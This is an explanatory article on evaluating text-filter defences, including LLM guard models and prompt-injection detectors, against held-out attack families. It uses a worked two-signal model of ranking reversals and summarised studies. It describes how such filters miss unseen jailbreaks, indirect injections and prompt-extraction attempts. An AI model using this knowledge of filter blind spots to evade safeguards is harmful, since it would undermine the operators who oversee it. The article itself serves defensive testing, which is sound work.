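# Testing text-filter defences against held-out attacks

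## Text filters, the attacks on them and the two ways of testing a defence

A text filter is a program that scores a piece of text and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Spam filters work this way, and so do many programs that screen social media posts and chatbot prompts. People who want to get blocked text through alter it until the filter misses it. The filter's operators respond with a defence, which here means any change to the filter, its training data or how it processes input that is meant to keep it working on altered text.

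Designers usually score a defence on the attacks they considered while building it. That score doesn't measure how well the defence will handle attacks they didn't think of, which attackers have strong reason to look for. Testing the defence on an attack kept out of the design gives at least some evidence about this. Two defences sometimes rank in the opposite order on this second test.

### Three uses of text filters

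Content moderation is the most familiar use of text filters. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, distinguish two automated methods. One compares each new post with a database of material that platforms have already flagged. The other uses a classifier, a program that has learned from many labelled examples and can also flag posts that no one has seen before. Unseen attacks are most serious for classifiers, because operators rely on them to judge new text.

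Companies that run language models also put filters in front of the model, behind it, or both. Such a filter is usually a language model or another trained classifier, and is commonly called a guard model. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes several, including Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained on 1.19 million prompts and responses with safety labels. Qwen3Guard judges both what the user typed and what the model answered. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), Perspective API returns a probability for each category of violation, whereas Llama Guard writes its verdict in words, and a prompt counts as unsafe if the word "unsafe" appears in the first line. An operator who has access to the model can usually still recover a score from a written verdict by using the probability the model gave to the word "unsafe".

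The remaining use is detecting machine-written text. Schools and publishers run detectors that estimate the likelihood that a language model produced an essay or manuscript. The attack text is machine output that someone has reworked to look human, and the harmless text is a person's own writing. These detectors more often flag text than block it, but the arithmetic is the same.

### From score to decision

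Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a tutorial page for developers, describes a spam filter that estimates the probability that an email is spam. The filter gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but raising the threshold to 0.95 sends the second to the inbox.

Real systems often add a step. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a prompt filter for language models that work in Bangla, which uses a rule with three outcomes. The filter refuses a prompt if the probability of the label "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it calculates an uncertainty score, which is one minus the probability of the most likely label, and sends the prompt to review if that score is at least 0.45. It passes all other prompts. For example, a prompt that gets 0.40 for "unsafe" and no more than 0.50 for any label goes to review. *BanglaVeilGuard*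 also describes a stricter deployment profile with an unsafe threshold of 0.35, under which the filter would refuse the same prompt.

No threshold is correct for every filter, so someone has to choose one. BanglaVeilGuard uses 0.43, chosen on a development set of 348 prompts as a compromise between catching unsafe prompts and blocking safe ones. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports results for a guard model with thresholds of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses. One filter in the *DecipherGuard* study instead sets its threshold so that only an acceptable share of safe prompts, such as 1%, would exceed it. Its score is not a probability but perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the text, and the resulting threshold was 106.

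### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Suppose a filter has scored 1,000 attack texts and 10,000 harmless ones at some fixed threshold, with these (invented) results:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack texts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless texts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attack texts that the filter blocks. If it blocks 900 out of 1,000, its recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. If it blocks 100 out of 10,000, the rate is 1%. Because most traffic is harmless, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate can still block more harmless texts than attacks. If only 10 attacks arrived with every 10,000 harmless texts, the same filter would block 9 attacks and 100 harmless texts. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but usually lowers recall too, so a recall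 figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random attack text scores higher than a random harmless text, so it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 1 means that every attack outscores every harmless text, and 0.5 is chance level. The 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless texts in the table form 10 million pairs. Each of the 900 blocked attacks outscores each of the 9,900 harmless texts that passed, so 8.91 million pairs are in the right order. Each of the 100 missed attacks scores below each of the 100 blocked harmless texts, so 10,000 pairs are in the wrong order. The AUROC must therefore lie between 0.891 and 0.999, and narrowing that range would require the individual scores.

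Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can be high even when a deployed filter misses most of an attack. *Escalate or Close* (2026) gives an example from a related field, the detection of malicious web requests. A detector built on the language model ModernBERT reached an average AUROC of 0.889 on a family of attacks absent from its training. But it gave 56% of those attacks a probability below 0.05, so it would have missed them at any threshold of 0.05 or above.

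### The attacks

Attackers can alter the characters in a text so that people still recognise the words but the filter receives unfamiliar strings. They can also paraphrase the text, which is a particular concern for detectors of machine-written text because these depend on the statistics of wording. Another method is to place a forbidden request inside a role-play or another setting that makes it look legitimate. Attackers can also embed instructions in emails, web pages or files that a language model reads, so that the attack reaches the model even though the user's own prompt is innocent. The field calls these last two methods jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study of prompt filters, includes both and adds attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions.

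Each of these classes contains many attack families, which are groups of attacks that alter or phrase text by the same method, such as one scheme for replacing characters. The family is the natural unit for testing because a filter trained on some attacks in a family has a good chance of catching the rest.

An alteration only counts as an attack if the text still serves its purpose. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, checked this for attacks that altered characters in toxic comments and added harmless words to dilute them. Ten people rated 200 comments, each person seeing either the original or the altered version, and the ratings showed no statistically significant drop in perceived toxicity. Without such a check, low recall might only mean that the alterations had made the texts harmless.

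### Two tests of a defence

Two common defences are input normalisation, which rewrites text into a standard form before the filter scores it, and adversarial training, which trains the filter on attacked examples with their correct labels. Kurita and colleagues tried adversarial training on a filter built from BERT, an early language model. The filter's recall was 0.914 on unaltered Wikipedia comments and fell to 0.604 under the attack. Training on comments altered by the same procedure raised recall under the attack to 0.765.

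That last number is the result of a known-attack test. A known attack is one that the designers had seen or used while building the defence. The test comments were new, but the filter had been trained on comments altered by the same method. A defence's recall on new examples of known attacks is its in-distribution recall. This is useful to measure because old attacks do recur, but it leaves out attacks the defence wasn't built for. Kurita and colleagues themselves note that adversarial training requires the defender to know the details of the incoming attack, which attackers can easily change.

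A held-out attack is one that the designers keep out of the training data, the rules, the tuning and the choice of threshold, and use only to test the finished defence. The defence's recall on such attacks is its held-out recall. In the invented example, the 1,000 attack texts, of which the filter blocked 900, might be fresh examples of known attacks. The tester then runs another 1,000 attack texts, from a family that played no part in the design, through the same filter at the same threshold. If the filter blocks 550 of them, its in-distribution recall is 90% and its held-out recall is 55%. The false-positive rate is still 1%, because neither the harmless texts nor the threshold has changed.

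The random train-test split that is routine in machine learning gives only the first of these numbers. Suppose a team has collected 5,000 attack texts, 1,000 from each of five families. It shuffles them, trains the filter on four fifths and tests it on the rest. Each family then has roughly 200 texts in the test part and about 800 in the training part. No text appears in both parts, but the filter has been trained on examples of every attack method in the test.

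Fomin measured how much a random split can overstate a filter's performance, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts and classifiers that read the internal activations of a language model. Five-fold cross-validation, which rotates a random split until every text has served once as a test text, gave an AUROC of 0.996. Leaving each dataset out of training in turn and testing on it gave 0.912. With three other language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The classifiers may have learned to recognise the source of a text, since a separate classifier could identify the dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin does not claim that this caused the gap, because removing the 14 features that most clearly depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUROC. These figures are not held-out recall, because a dataset is not an attack family and one family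 can appear in several datasets. They still give reason to doubt that a score of 0.99 from a random split predicts performance on unfamiliar text.

Even the known-attack test is unreliable if the model has already seen some of the examples. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a recall of 0.999 for its guard model on a set of Russian prompt injections, but notes that the model had seen part of that set, so the figure is not an independent estimate of its performance on new text.

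A defence can do well on a held-out test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluated a detector called AdvGuard on four families of attack, leaving one family at a time out of both training and validation. Mean recall on the omitted family was 99.98%, with no false positives. All four families aimed to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions, so the omitted family may have had much in common with the other three. The test also used fixed sets of texts, and an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and tailors the attack to it, is harder to stop.

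### Where the held-out test came from

The idea is older than guard models and has two main sources. One is domain generalisation, the study of how to learn from data gathered under several conditions so as to do well under a new one, which dates back to work by Blanchard and others in 2011. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared its methods on the same seven image datasets, hiding one domain at a time and training on the others. In one dataset the domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles, so the model is always tested on an angle it has not trained on. They found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the specialised algorithms. They also complained that many papers did not say how they had chosen their settings, so data from the hidden domain may have been used to choose them. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out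 protocol descends directly from this work.

The other source is research on adversarial images, pictures with small changes that make a classifier go wrong. Most defences of the 2010s were trained and tested on the same mathematically convenient kind of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, objected that real attackers are not restricted in this way. They defined an unforeseen attack as one that is unknown to the designer of the defence and leaves the true label of the image unchanged, and they assembled six attacks for testing only, including simulated fog and snow. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) formalised the problem by allowing the attacker every change the learner trained against, plus others. This makes the attacker stronger than expected, which is slightly different from testing only on an unseen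 family of attacks.

Kang and colleagues had already shown why the second test is worth running. They trained image classifiers against an attack that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, and scored them on a scale where 100 roughly matches a model trained for the attack in question. Raising the permitted change during training from 4 to 16 lifted the score on that known attack from 72.1 to 89.1, but lowered the average score on the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. This is a ranking reversal, in which one defence does better on the known attack and the other does better on the attacks kept out of the design.

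## How a held-out attack can reverse the ranking of two defences

Kang and colleagues found their reversal in image classifiers, but the pattern doesn't depend on images or neural networks. It also occurs in a model that describes each text with only two numbers, which is simple enough to show exactly when a reversal happens.

### A model with two signals

Suppose a filter can measure two properties of each text. The core signal measures bad content, for example how abusive a comment is. The trace measures some mark that the known attack leaves, such as unusual characters or a stock phrase. Within each class of text the two signals are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. Only the averages differ:

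| | Average core signal | Average trace |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 0 | 0 |
| Known attack | 2.5 | 3 |
| Held-out attack | 2.5 | 0 |

The held-out attack has as much bad content as the known attack. It works by a different method, so it doesn't leave the trace.

Defence A uses both signals, as a filter might after adversarial training on the known attack. It weights them in the best way for telling known attacks from harmless texts. When signals are independent and equally spread, the best weights are proportional to the differences between the averages, here 2.5 and 3. The sum 2.5 × core + 3 × trace has a standard deviation of √(2.5² + 3²) = 3.905. Dividing by 3.905 gives a score with a standard deviation of 1:

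score of A = 0.640 × core + 0.768 × trace

Defence B's score is the core signal alone, perhaps because input normalisation strips out the trace before the text reaches the filter.

Harmless texts average 0 on both scores. A normal variable lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time, so a threshold of 2.326 gives each defence a false-positive rate of 1%. A defence's recall on an attack then depends only on the attack's average score. It equals Φ(average score − 2.326), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

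| | Average score | Minus threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, known attack | 0.640 × 2.5 + 0.768 × 3 = 3.905 | 1.579 | 94% |
| A, held-out attack | 0.640 × 2.5 + 0.768 × 0 = 1.600 | −0.726 | 23% |
| B, known attack | 2.5 | 0.174 | 57% |
| B, held-out attack | 2.5 | 0.174 | 57% |

This is a ranking reversal because, at the same false-positive rate, A has higher recall than B on the in-distribution attack but lower recall on the held-out one. If A's recall had dropped from 94% to 60%, A would have lost far more recall than B but remained the better defence on both attacks, so the ranking would not have reversed.

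The ranking of A and B reverses at every false-positive rate because A gives known attacks a higher average score than B does (3.905 against 2.5) and held-out attacks a lower one (1.600 against 2.5). The AUROC ranking reverses too. A's AUROC falls from 0.997 on the known attack to 0.871 on the held-out attack, while B's is 0.961 on both.

### Why defence A loses

A was trained well, and it did not just memorise a small set of examples. In this model, the log of the odds that a text is a known attack rather than a harmless text is 2.5 × core + 3 × trace, plus a constant. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no filter with a 1% false-positive rate can catch more known attacks than one that sets a threshold on that quantity. That maximum is 94%, and A reaches it. More data of the same kind would only bring a learner's weights closer to A's, and designers who validated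 on fresh known attacks would pick A over B.

Defence A does worse on the held-out attack because it learned the known attack so well. It gives the core signal a weight of 0.640 instead of 1, and the rest of its score comes from the trace, which is only noise in held-out attacks and harmless texts. The threshold has to stay high enough to keep that noise from blocking harmless texts, but only 64% of the held-out attack's core signal counts towards reaching it.

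A designer isn't limited to A and B. Other weights give other filters, all with a threshold of 2.326 once the score has a standard deviation of 1:

| Weight on core : weight on trace | Recall, known attack | Recall, held-out attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 (trace only) | 75% | 1% |
| 1 : 2 | 93% | 11% |
| 2.5 : 3 (defence A) | 94% | 23% |
| 2 : 1 | 89% | 46% |
| 1 : 0 (defence B) | 57% | 57% |

From the trace-only filter to A, both recalls rise because each step adds useful information about bad content. From A to B, known-attack recall falls while held-out recall rises. The known-attack score would therefore seem a good guide to the held-out score if we tested only the first three filters, but a poor one if we tested only the last three. Compared with A, the 2 : 1 filter loses about 5 points on the known attack and gains about 23 on the held-out one, so a large held-out gain can come with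 only a small loss on the known attack.

### When no reversal occurs

The ranking reverses only if the held-out attack loses most of the trace. If the trace averages r in that attack instead of 0, A's average score on it is (2.5² + 3r) / 3.905, which is below B's 2.5 only if r is less than about 1.17. So if the held-out attack keeps more than 39% of the trace, A does better on both attacks. At r = 2, A catches 79% of held-out attacks and B still catches 57%. AdvGuard's near-perfect recall on omitted families might be a case like this.

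The ranking also doesn't reverse if building A improved the core signal enough. Suppose training on attacked examples taught A to recognise bad content better, so that its core signal averages 4 for both attacks, while B's still averages 2.5. A then catches 99.6% of known attacks and 81% of held-out ones, beating B on both even though it still puts weight on the trace. The two defences break even on held-out attacks when A's core signal averages about 3.35. A's drop in recall of nearly 19 points would look bad in a report, but A would still be the better choice.

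The stronger the trace in the known attack, the larger the reversal. If the trace averages 1 instead of 3, A catches 64% of known attacks and 50% of held-out ones, against B's 57%. The ranking still reverses, but a small test could easily miss it. If the trace averages 5, A catches 99.9% of known attacks and only 11% of held-out ones. In this model, an excellent score on the known attack can be a warning sign, because it may come from a very strong trace.

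Even after a reversal, the defence that comes out ahead may be of little use. If the held-out attack has a core signal of only 1, B catches 9% of it and A catches 5%.

### Shortcut learning

Relying on the trace is what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Much of the literature calls the property that such a rule relies on a "spurious feature". The word "spurious" can mislead, because the link between the trace and the attack is real in the training data but doesn't hold elsewhere.

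In the two-signal model, using the shortcut raises known-attack recall from 57% to 94%. Trained classifiers can also rely on shortcuts that one would not expect them to need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that linear classifiers picked up spurious features even on tasks that were easy to learn. They traced this to geometric and statistical skews that spurious correlations produce in training data. So it would be unsafe to assume that a filter ignores a trace just because the bad content is easy to spot.

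Shortcuts are a bigger problem for filters that face attackers than for most other uses of machine learning, where nobody is trying to remove the shortcut. An attacker needs the bad content but usually doesn't need the trace that the filter uses as a shortcut. That trace is a by-product of one attack method and tends to disappear when the attacker changes method.

### Evidence that the two scores usually rise together

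The largest body of evidence suggests that reversals are less common than the model might imply, although it concerns images and naturally occurring changes in data more than text and attacks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on fresh data from its training distribution and on data from a different one. The different data included a re-creation of an existing photo collection, satellite images from later years, wildlife camera images from new places and images with artificial fog.

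They plotted the two accuracies against each other after a probit transform, which is the inverse of Φ. In the two-signal model, the same transform would turn recall back into the distance between the average score and the threshold. On this scale the models lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation. It accounted for 99.0% for fog and 98.4% for satellite images. Accuracy could be much lower on the new data, but the models that did best on the familiar data still did best there. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line.

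If text filters always behaved like this, a known-attack test would be enough to rank two defences, and a held-out test would only measure how much each one's performance drops.

But Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, which show that the kind of change matters even among harmless-looking ones. In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumours in tissue images, and the new data come from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. That figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that it varied most in the directions in which the images vary most.

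### Evidence that they sometimes move apart

Teney, Oh and colleagues looked at Camelyon17 more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), where "ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution. They took ten copies of a neural network that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They then retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten further seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly all of the ten groups, the models with higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one.

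They also trained about 24,000 last layers with an added penalty that pushes models to rely on different features, because the differences in familiar-hospital accuracy were small. The new models covered a much wider range, which made the inverse pattern obvious. A rising pattern appeared next to it, as though accuracy on the new hospital climbs to a peak and then declines while accuracy on the familiar ones keeps improving. The weight table has the same shape. Held-out recall rises with known-attack recall until the filter reaches A, then falls as known-attack recall continues to rise from A to B. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a similar moon-shaped relation between accuracies on different subgroups of data when spurious correlations are present.

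Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this inverse pattern because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the models with ten passes of training and put all ten groups in one plot, the pattern vanished and a vertical line remained, with similar accuracy on the familiar hospitals and widely varying accuracy on the new one. Tuning every model for the best familiar score has much the same effect, because it discards the models that could have shown a trade-off. The same criticism applies to anyone who picks the best version of each defence on known attacks and then runs the held-out test only on those versions.

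The same paper reports inverse patterns, to differing extents, in four of five further datasets. It also collects cases from other work, including one on text. On three natural language inference benchmarks, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, methods that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. Those benchmarks involve severe shifts and well-known biases in the training data. In question answering, where the shifts were milder, the same researchers found that the two scores rose together.

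Teney and colleagues admit that it is hard to estimate how often inverse patterns occur. They show that the patterns do occur in real data, so it is risky to assume that the defence with the higher known-attack score is always the better one. Their evidence doesn't overturn the finding that the scores rise together for many ordinary changes in data.

### What separates the cases

Teney and colleagues suggest that whether the ranking reverses depends on the size of the shift. With a small shift, most of the useful features still work, and a model that is better on familiar data is also better on new data. With a larger shift, some features become misleading, and the model that is better on familiar data can be worse on new data. With an extreme shift, hardly any features remain useful, and every model does badly. They call this ordering informal, but they prove for a linear regression that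 adding a spurious feature lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on new data if the feature's relation to the outcome changes enough. In the two-signal model, the trace plays the role of the spurious feature.

The size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, though, because it also matters whether the shift affects something that only one defence relies on. Going from the known to the held-out attack lowers the average trace by 3. If the average of some third property that neither defence measures had changed by 3 instead, neither recall would have changed.

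A theorem from Miller and colleagues shows why the direction of a shift matters. They consider two classes of data with normally distributed features in d dimensions. In the new data, the gap between the class averages is rescaled by a factor α, the spread is rescaled by a factor γ, and the averages also move a fixed distance β in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, the probit of the new accuracy is close to α/γ times the probit of the old accuracy, and the possible deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This is because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses, so the movement hardly affects its score. All the classifiers then undergo the same rescaling, and their order stays the same.

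In the two-signal model, the movement runs exactly along the trace, which A relies on heavily and B doesn't use at all. Miller and colleagues note that the straight line can disappear when an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of movement. An attacker who has studied a filter is such an adversary. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter but switches to a different method may cause the same movement, because the trace belonged to the old method. This seems a good reason to give the straight-line results less weight for text filters than for satellite images, although I wouldn't expect every new attack to cause a reversal.

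Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training labels, together with irrelevant features, can also be enough to turn the relation negative. According to the published version, larger datasets don't fix this and may make it worse. Toxicity labels are often matters of opinion, so moderation filters could well have this problem.

A strong positive correlation across a whole test set can hide a subset on which the correlation is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 710 language models trained to label online comments as toxic or not. They tested the models on 52,823 new comments with a different mix of references to gender, religion and race. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on familiar comments and accuracy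 on the new ones was 0.98. The researchers then used an optimiser to search for a subset of the new comments that made this correlation as negative as possible. It was −0.96 on the 25,000 comments selected, but still 0.98 on 25,000 picked at random. The correlation on the selected comments was also negative for models not used in the selection.

This result is the closest of these to a working text filter, but it needs careful interpretation. The optimiser was set up to find a reversal, so the result shows that one exists but not how often a tester would encounter one. A correlation can also exaggerate how consistently the order flips. When calculated from the models' ranks alone, the correlation was −0.73. The study also measured accuracy, which combines missed toxic comments with wrongly flagged harmless ones, so part of the effect could come from some models flagging more readily than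 others. Still, an average over several held-out attacks could hide a reversal on one of them, so it makes sense to look at each attack family separately.

A test may also be unable to expose a shortcut. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a change in data reliably shows whether a model depends on spurious features. Under those conditions, accuracy before the change should not have a strong positive relation to accuracy after it. Most of the leading benchmarks do show such a relation, and the paper concludes that these benchmarks are poor tests of dependence on spurious features. If this is right, part of the reassuring evidence comes from tests that left the shortcuts in place. A held-out attack that still carries the trace would have the same defect.

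### A pair of prompt-injection detectors

*Prompt-Injection Classification* (Behring, 2026) provides a possible example with real text detectors. It is an unreviewed prototype study by one person, so its figures deserve less trust than those above. Behring trained detectors on direct prompt injections, in which the user's own text tries to override a model's instructions. One detector was ModernBERT fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The other, a frozen probe, left ModernBERT unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its internal representation of the text.

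On further direct injections and harmless texts, the fine-tuned detector had an AUROC of 0.993 and the probe 0.907. Behring then tested both on a pool of 412 attacks and 689 harmless texts from other sources. The attacks included indirect prompt injections and jailbreak-style questions. The ranking reversed on this pool, where the fine-tuned detector had an AUROC of 0.383 and the probe 0.515. The 95% confidence intervals of these two figures were far apart.

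An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than chance, which ordinary overfitting wouldn't explain. Behring proposes that the fine-tuned detector learned a shortcut, relying on the typical wording of direct injections. Almost half of the harmless texts in the pool were written to resemble such injections, while many of the attacks lacked their wording. A simple detector based on word and character frequencies had nearly the same scores, 0.992 and 0.371, which fits this explanation. Behring acknowledges that the study doesn't demonstrate the mechanism directly.

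The two-signal model can produce an AUROC below chance in the same way. For example, some harmless texts might happen to carry the trace, averaging 0 on the core signal and 3 on the trace. Defence A gives them an average score of 2.30, against 1.60 for the held-out attack, so its AUROC for separating the two is 0.31. It would also block 49% of these harmless texts, while defence B would still block 1%.

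Behring's pair is, however, a weak example of one useful defence overtaking another. The probe's winning score is barely better than guessing. *Results*, the page of tables that accompanies the study, gives separate figures for the two sources that contain both attacks and harmless texts. The detectors are almost level on both, at 0.528 against 0.542 and 0.530 against 0.537, so most of the pooled difference depends on which texts Behring combined. The recall figures don't show a reversal either. With thresholds meant to give a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 6.3% of test attacks and the fine-tuned detector caught 42.4%, but the probe blocked 1.0% of harmless texts and the fine-tuned detector blocked 11.5%. Because the false-positive rates differ, the recall figures can't establish which detector is better.

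## Choosing the attack to hold out and keeping it out of the design

In the two-signal model, the held-out attack lacks the trace by definition, but a real held-out attack may contain it. A tester rarely knows which trace a filter has learned, so choosing what to hold out is partly a guess about which differences will matter. The tester then has to keep the chosen attack out of the training data and away from everything else that shapes the defence.

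### What can be held out

A tester can hold out anything from a single text to a whole category of attacks. These options run roughly from the weakest test to the strongest:

| Held out | What the training data may still contain |
|---|---|
| Single texts | Near-copies of the test texts, and every attack method |
| Groups of near-duplicates | Other texts from the same source, and every attack method |
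| A dataset | The same attack methods, collected by other people |
| An attack family | Other families with a similar method or aim |
| A whole category, such as all indirect prompt injections | Attacks from other categories |

A random split holds out individual texts, but attack collections are repetitive. One template can produce hundreds of texts that differ by a few words, so a random split leaves near-copies of many test texts in the training part. Grouping near-duplicates first and putting each group entirely on one side avoids this. The tester should compare texts in the form the filter reads. *PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a study of news recommenders, discards rewritten headlines that become identical once the recommender has split them into tokens and cut them to length. A filter that normalises its input needs the same check, because normalisation can turn two different-looking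 attacks into the same string.

Fomin looked for copies across the 18 datasets of prompts in the study described earlier. Exact duplicates made up 10.5% of the prompts, and all of them were shared between harmless datasets. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its copies from the others, so false-positive rates on left-out harmless text may be slightly too low. The duplicates don't affect the recall figures, because no attack appeared in two datasets.

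To hold out a family of attacks, testers must decide where one family ends and the next begins. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on AI agents that run programs. They sorted 17 kinds of threat into 12 mechanics according to what a monitor could observe, such as a direct read of stored credentials, then combined these into seven groups to hold out. The same mechanic can arrive in a file, a web page or the user's own prompt, so dividing attacks by delivery route would have left it on both sides of the split. Their detectors read records of program activity as well as text, but the reasoning also applies to text filters. Testers should group attacks by method, not by the publisher of the examples or the topic they mention.

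### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Many public collections don't label attack families, so it is convenient to hold out a whole dataset instead, as Fomin's study did. Two of the 18 datasets used the same system prompt and kind of attack, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 datasets, one for each round. Of these, six contained only attacks, five only harmless texts and six both.

The classifiers were linear probes. This table compares their AUROC in ordinary cross-validation with the AUROC over all left-out texts:

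| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the largest gap as 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for that model differ by 16.9. The four probes have nearly equal cross-validation scores, with the Llama probe last. On left-out datasets, the Llama probe is a close second and well ahead of both Qwen probes. This resembles a ranking reversal, but across datasets rather than attacks, and the differences in cross-validation scores are tiny.

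An official test set doesn't solve the problem if it comes from the same source as the training data. Six of the datasets had one, and the Llama probe scored an AUROC of 0.997 on them. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, accuracy was 99.5% on the official test set and 79.4% when the whole dataset was left out of training. The figures were 94.5% and 69.1% for the jayavibhav dataset, and 97.9% and 96.7% for safeguard.

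The probes seem most likely to be recognising sources in datasets made up entirely of attacks, where the source alone is enough to predict the label. Fomin's dataset-identity classifier reached 96.6% accuracy using the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the activations as many mostly inactive features. On the raw activations behind the 0.912, its accuracy was 89.1%, still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing. Single-label datasets can't be the whole explanation, because the accuracy gap still averaged 12.5 points on five of the six datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts.

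The study also compared probes on raw activations with probes on the autoencoder's features, and which did better depended on the language model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the raw probe was right on 81.8% of left-out texts and the autoencoder probe on 74.5%. With Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder probe was ahead, at 76.2% to 68.3%. Testing only one language model could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which type of probe generalises better. Results on single datasets varied even more. On InjecAgent, where the attacks are in the output of software tools, Fomin's probe caught 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

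### Why a new dataset is not a new attack

A filter can do badly on a held-out dataset because of its formatting, topics, sources or labelling habits, as well as its attack methods. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests, though some in HarmBench have added context. When Fomin left AdvBench out of the training data, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of it. The probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench when that dataset was left out, even though the training data then included AdvBench. The low figure is weak evidence about how the probe handles unfamiliar attack methods, because it had already been trained on attacks of the same general kind.

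Conversely, a left-out dataset may contain a familiar attack in a familiar format. High recall on it then shows only that two collectors gathered similar material. Fomin warns that the method understates the performance drop in deployment when the datasets share a methodology.

Fomin went one step further and left out whole categories. Compared with leaving out single datasets, this lowered overall accuracy by another 2.6 points and AUROC by 2.8. The effect was very uneven:

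| Category left out | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless texts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Accuracy on harmful requests fell sharply because AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other in the probe's input, so training on one had helped the probe classify the other. The small change for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. The jailbreak category held only two datasets, but the study's descriptions of two of the mixed datasets also mention jailbreaks. If those datasets stayed in training, the probe was still trained on jailbreaks, and the test did not fully hold them out.

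Holding out more datasets doesn't always make the test harder. Recall on LLMail, a set of injections hidden in emails, rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of indirect injections were held out too. Fomin attributes this to removing a confusing signal.

### A near-perfect result on left-out families

Leaving out attack families tests something closer to what an operator cares about, but the result depends on how different the families are. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports a mean recall of 99.98% for AdvGuard, averaged from 100% on three left-out families and 99.90% on the fourth. Each round used about 8,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, half of them harmless.

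The examples in this test were sets of queries rather than single texts. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier query in the same session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request produces a growing chain or tree of linked queries, whereas ordinary questions mostly stay separate. A neural network then classifies the tree by its shape and the strength of its links. The four families generate their queries differently (by paraphrasing, numerical optimisation, a trained attacking agent and random mutation), but they all send many related queries, which is the pattern the network detects.

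Other figures in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* suggest that a filter that reads one query at a time catches some attack families much more easily than others. PromptGuard 2, a released filter of that kind, caught roughly 96% of paraphrased queries, 93% of mutated ones, 57% of optimised ones and 35% of the agent's. The paper also tested AdvGuard without its neural network, leaving a statistical test that flags any group of queries with unusually high total similarity. This test does not learn from examples of attacks, yet it caught all the attacks in three streams of ordinary conversation, with false-positive rates between 0% and 6.7%.

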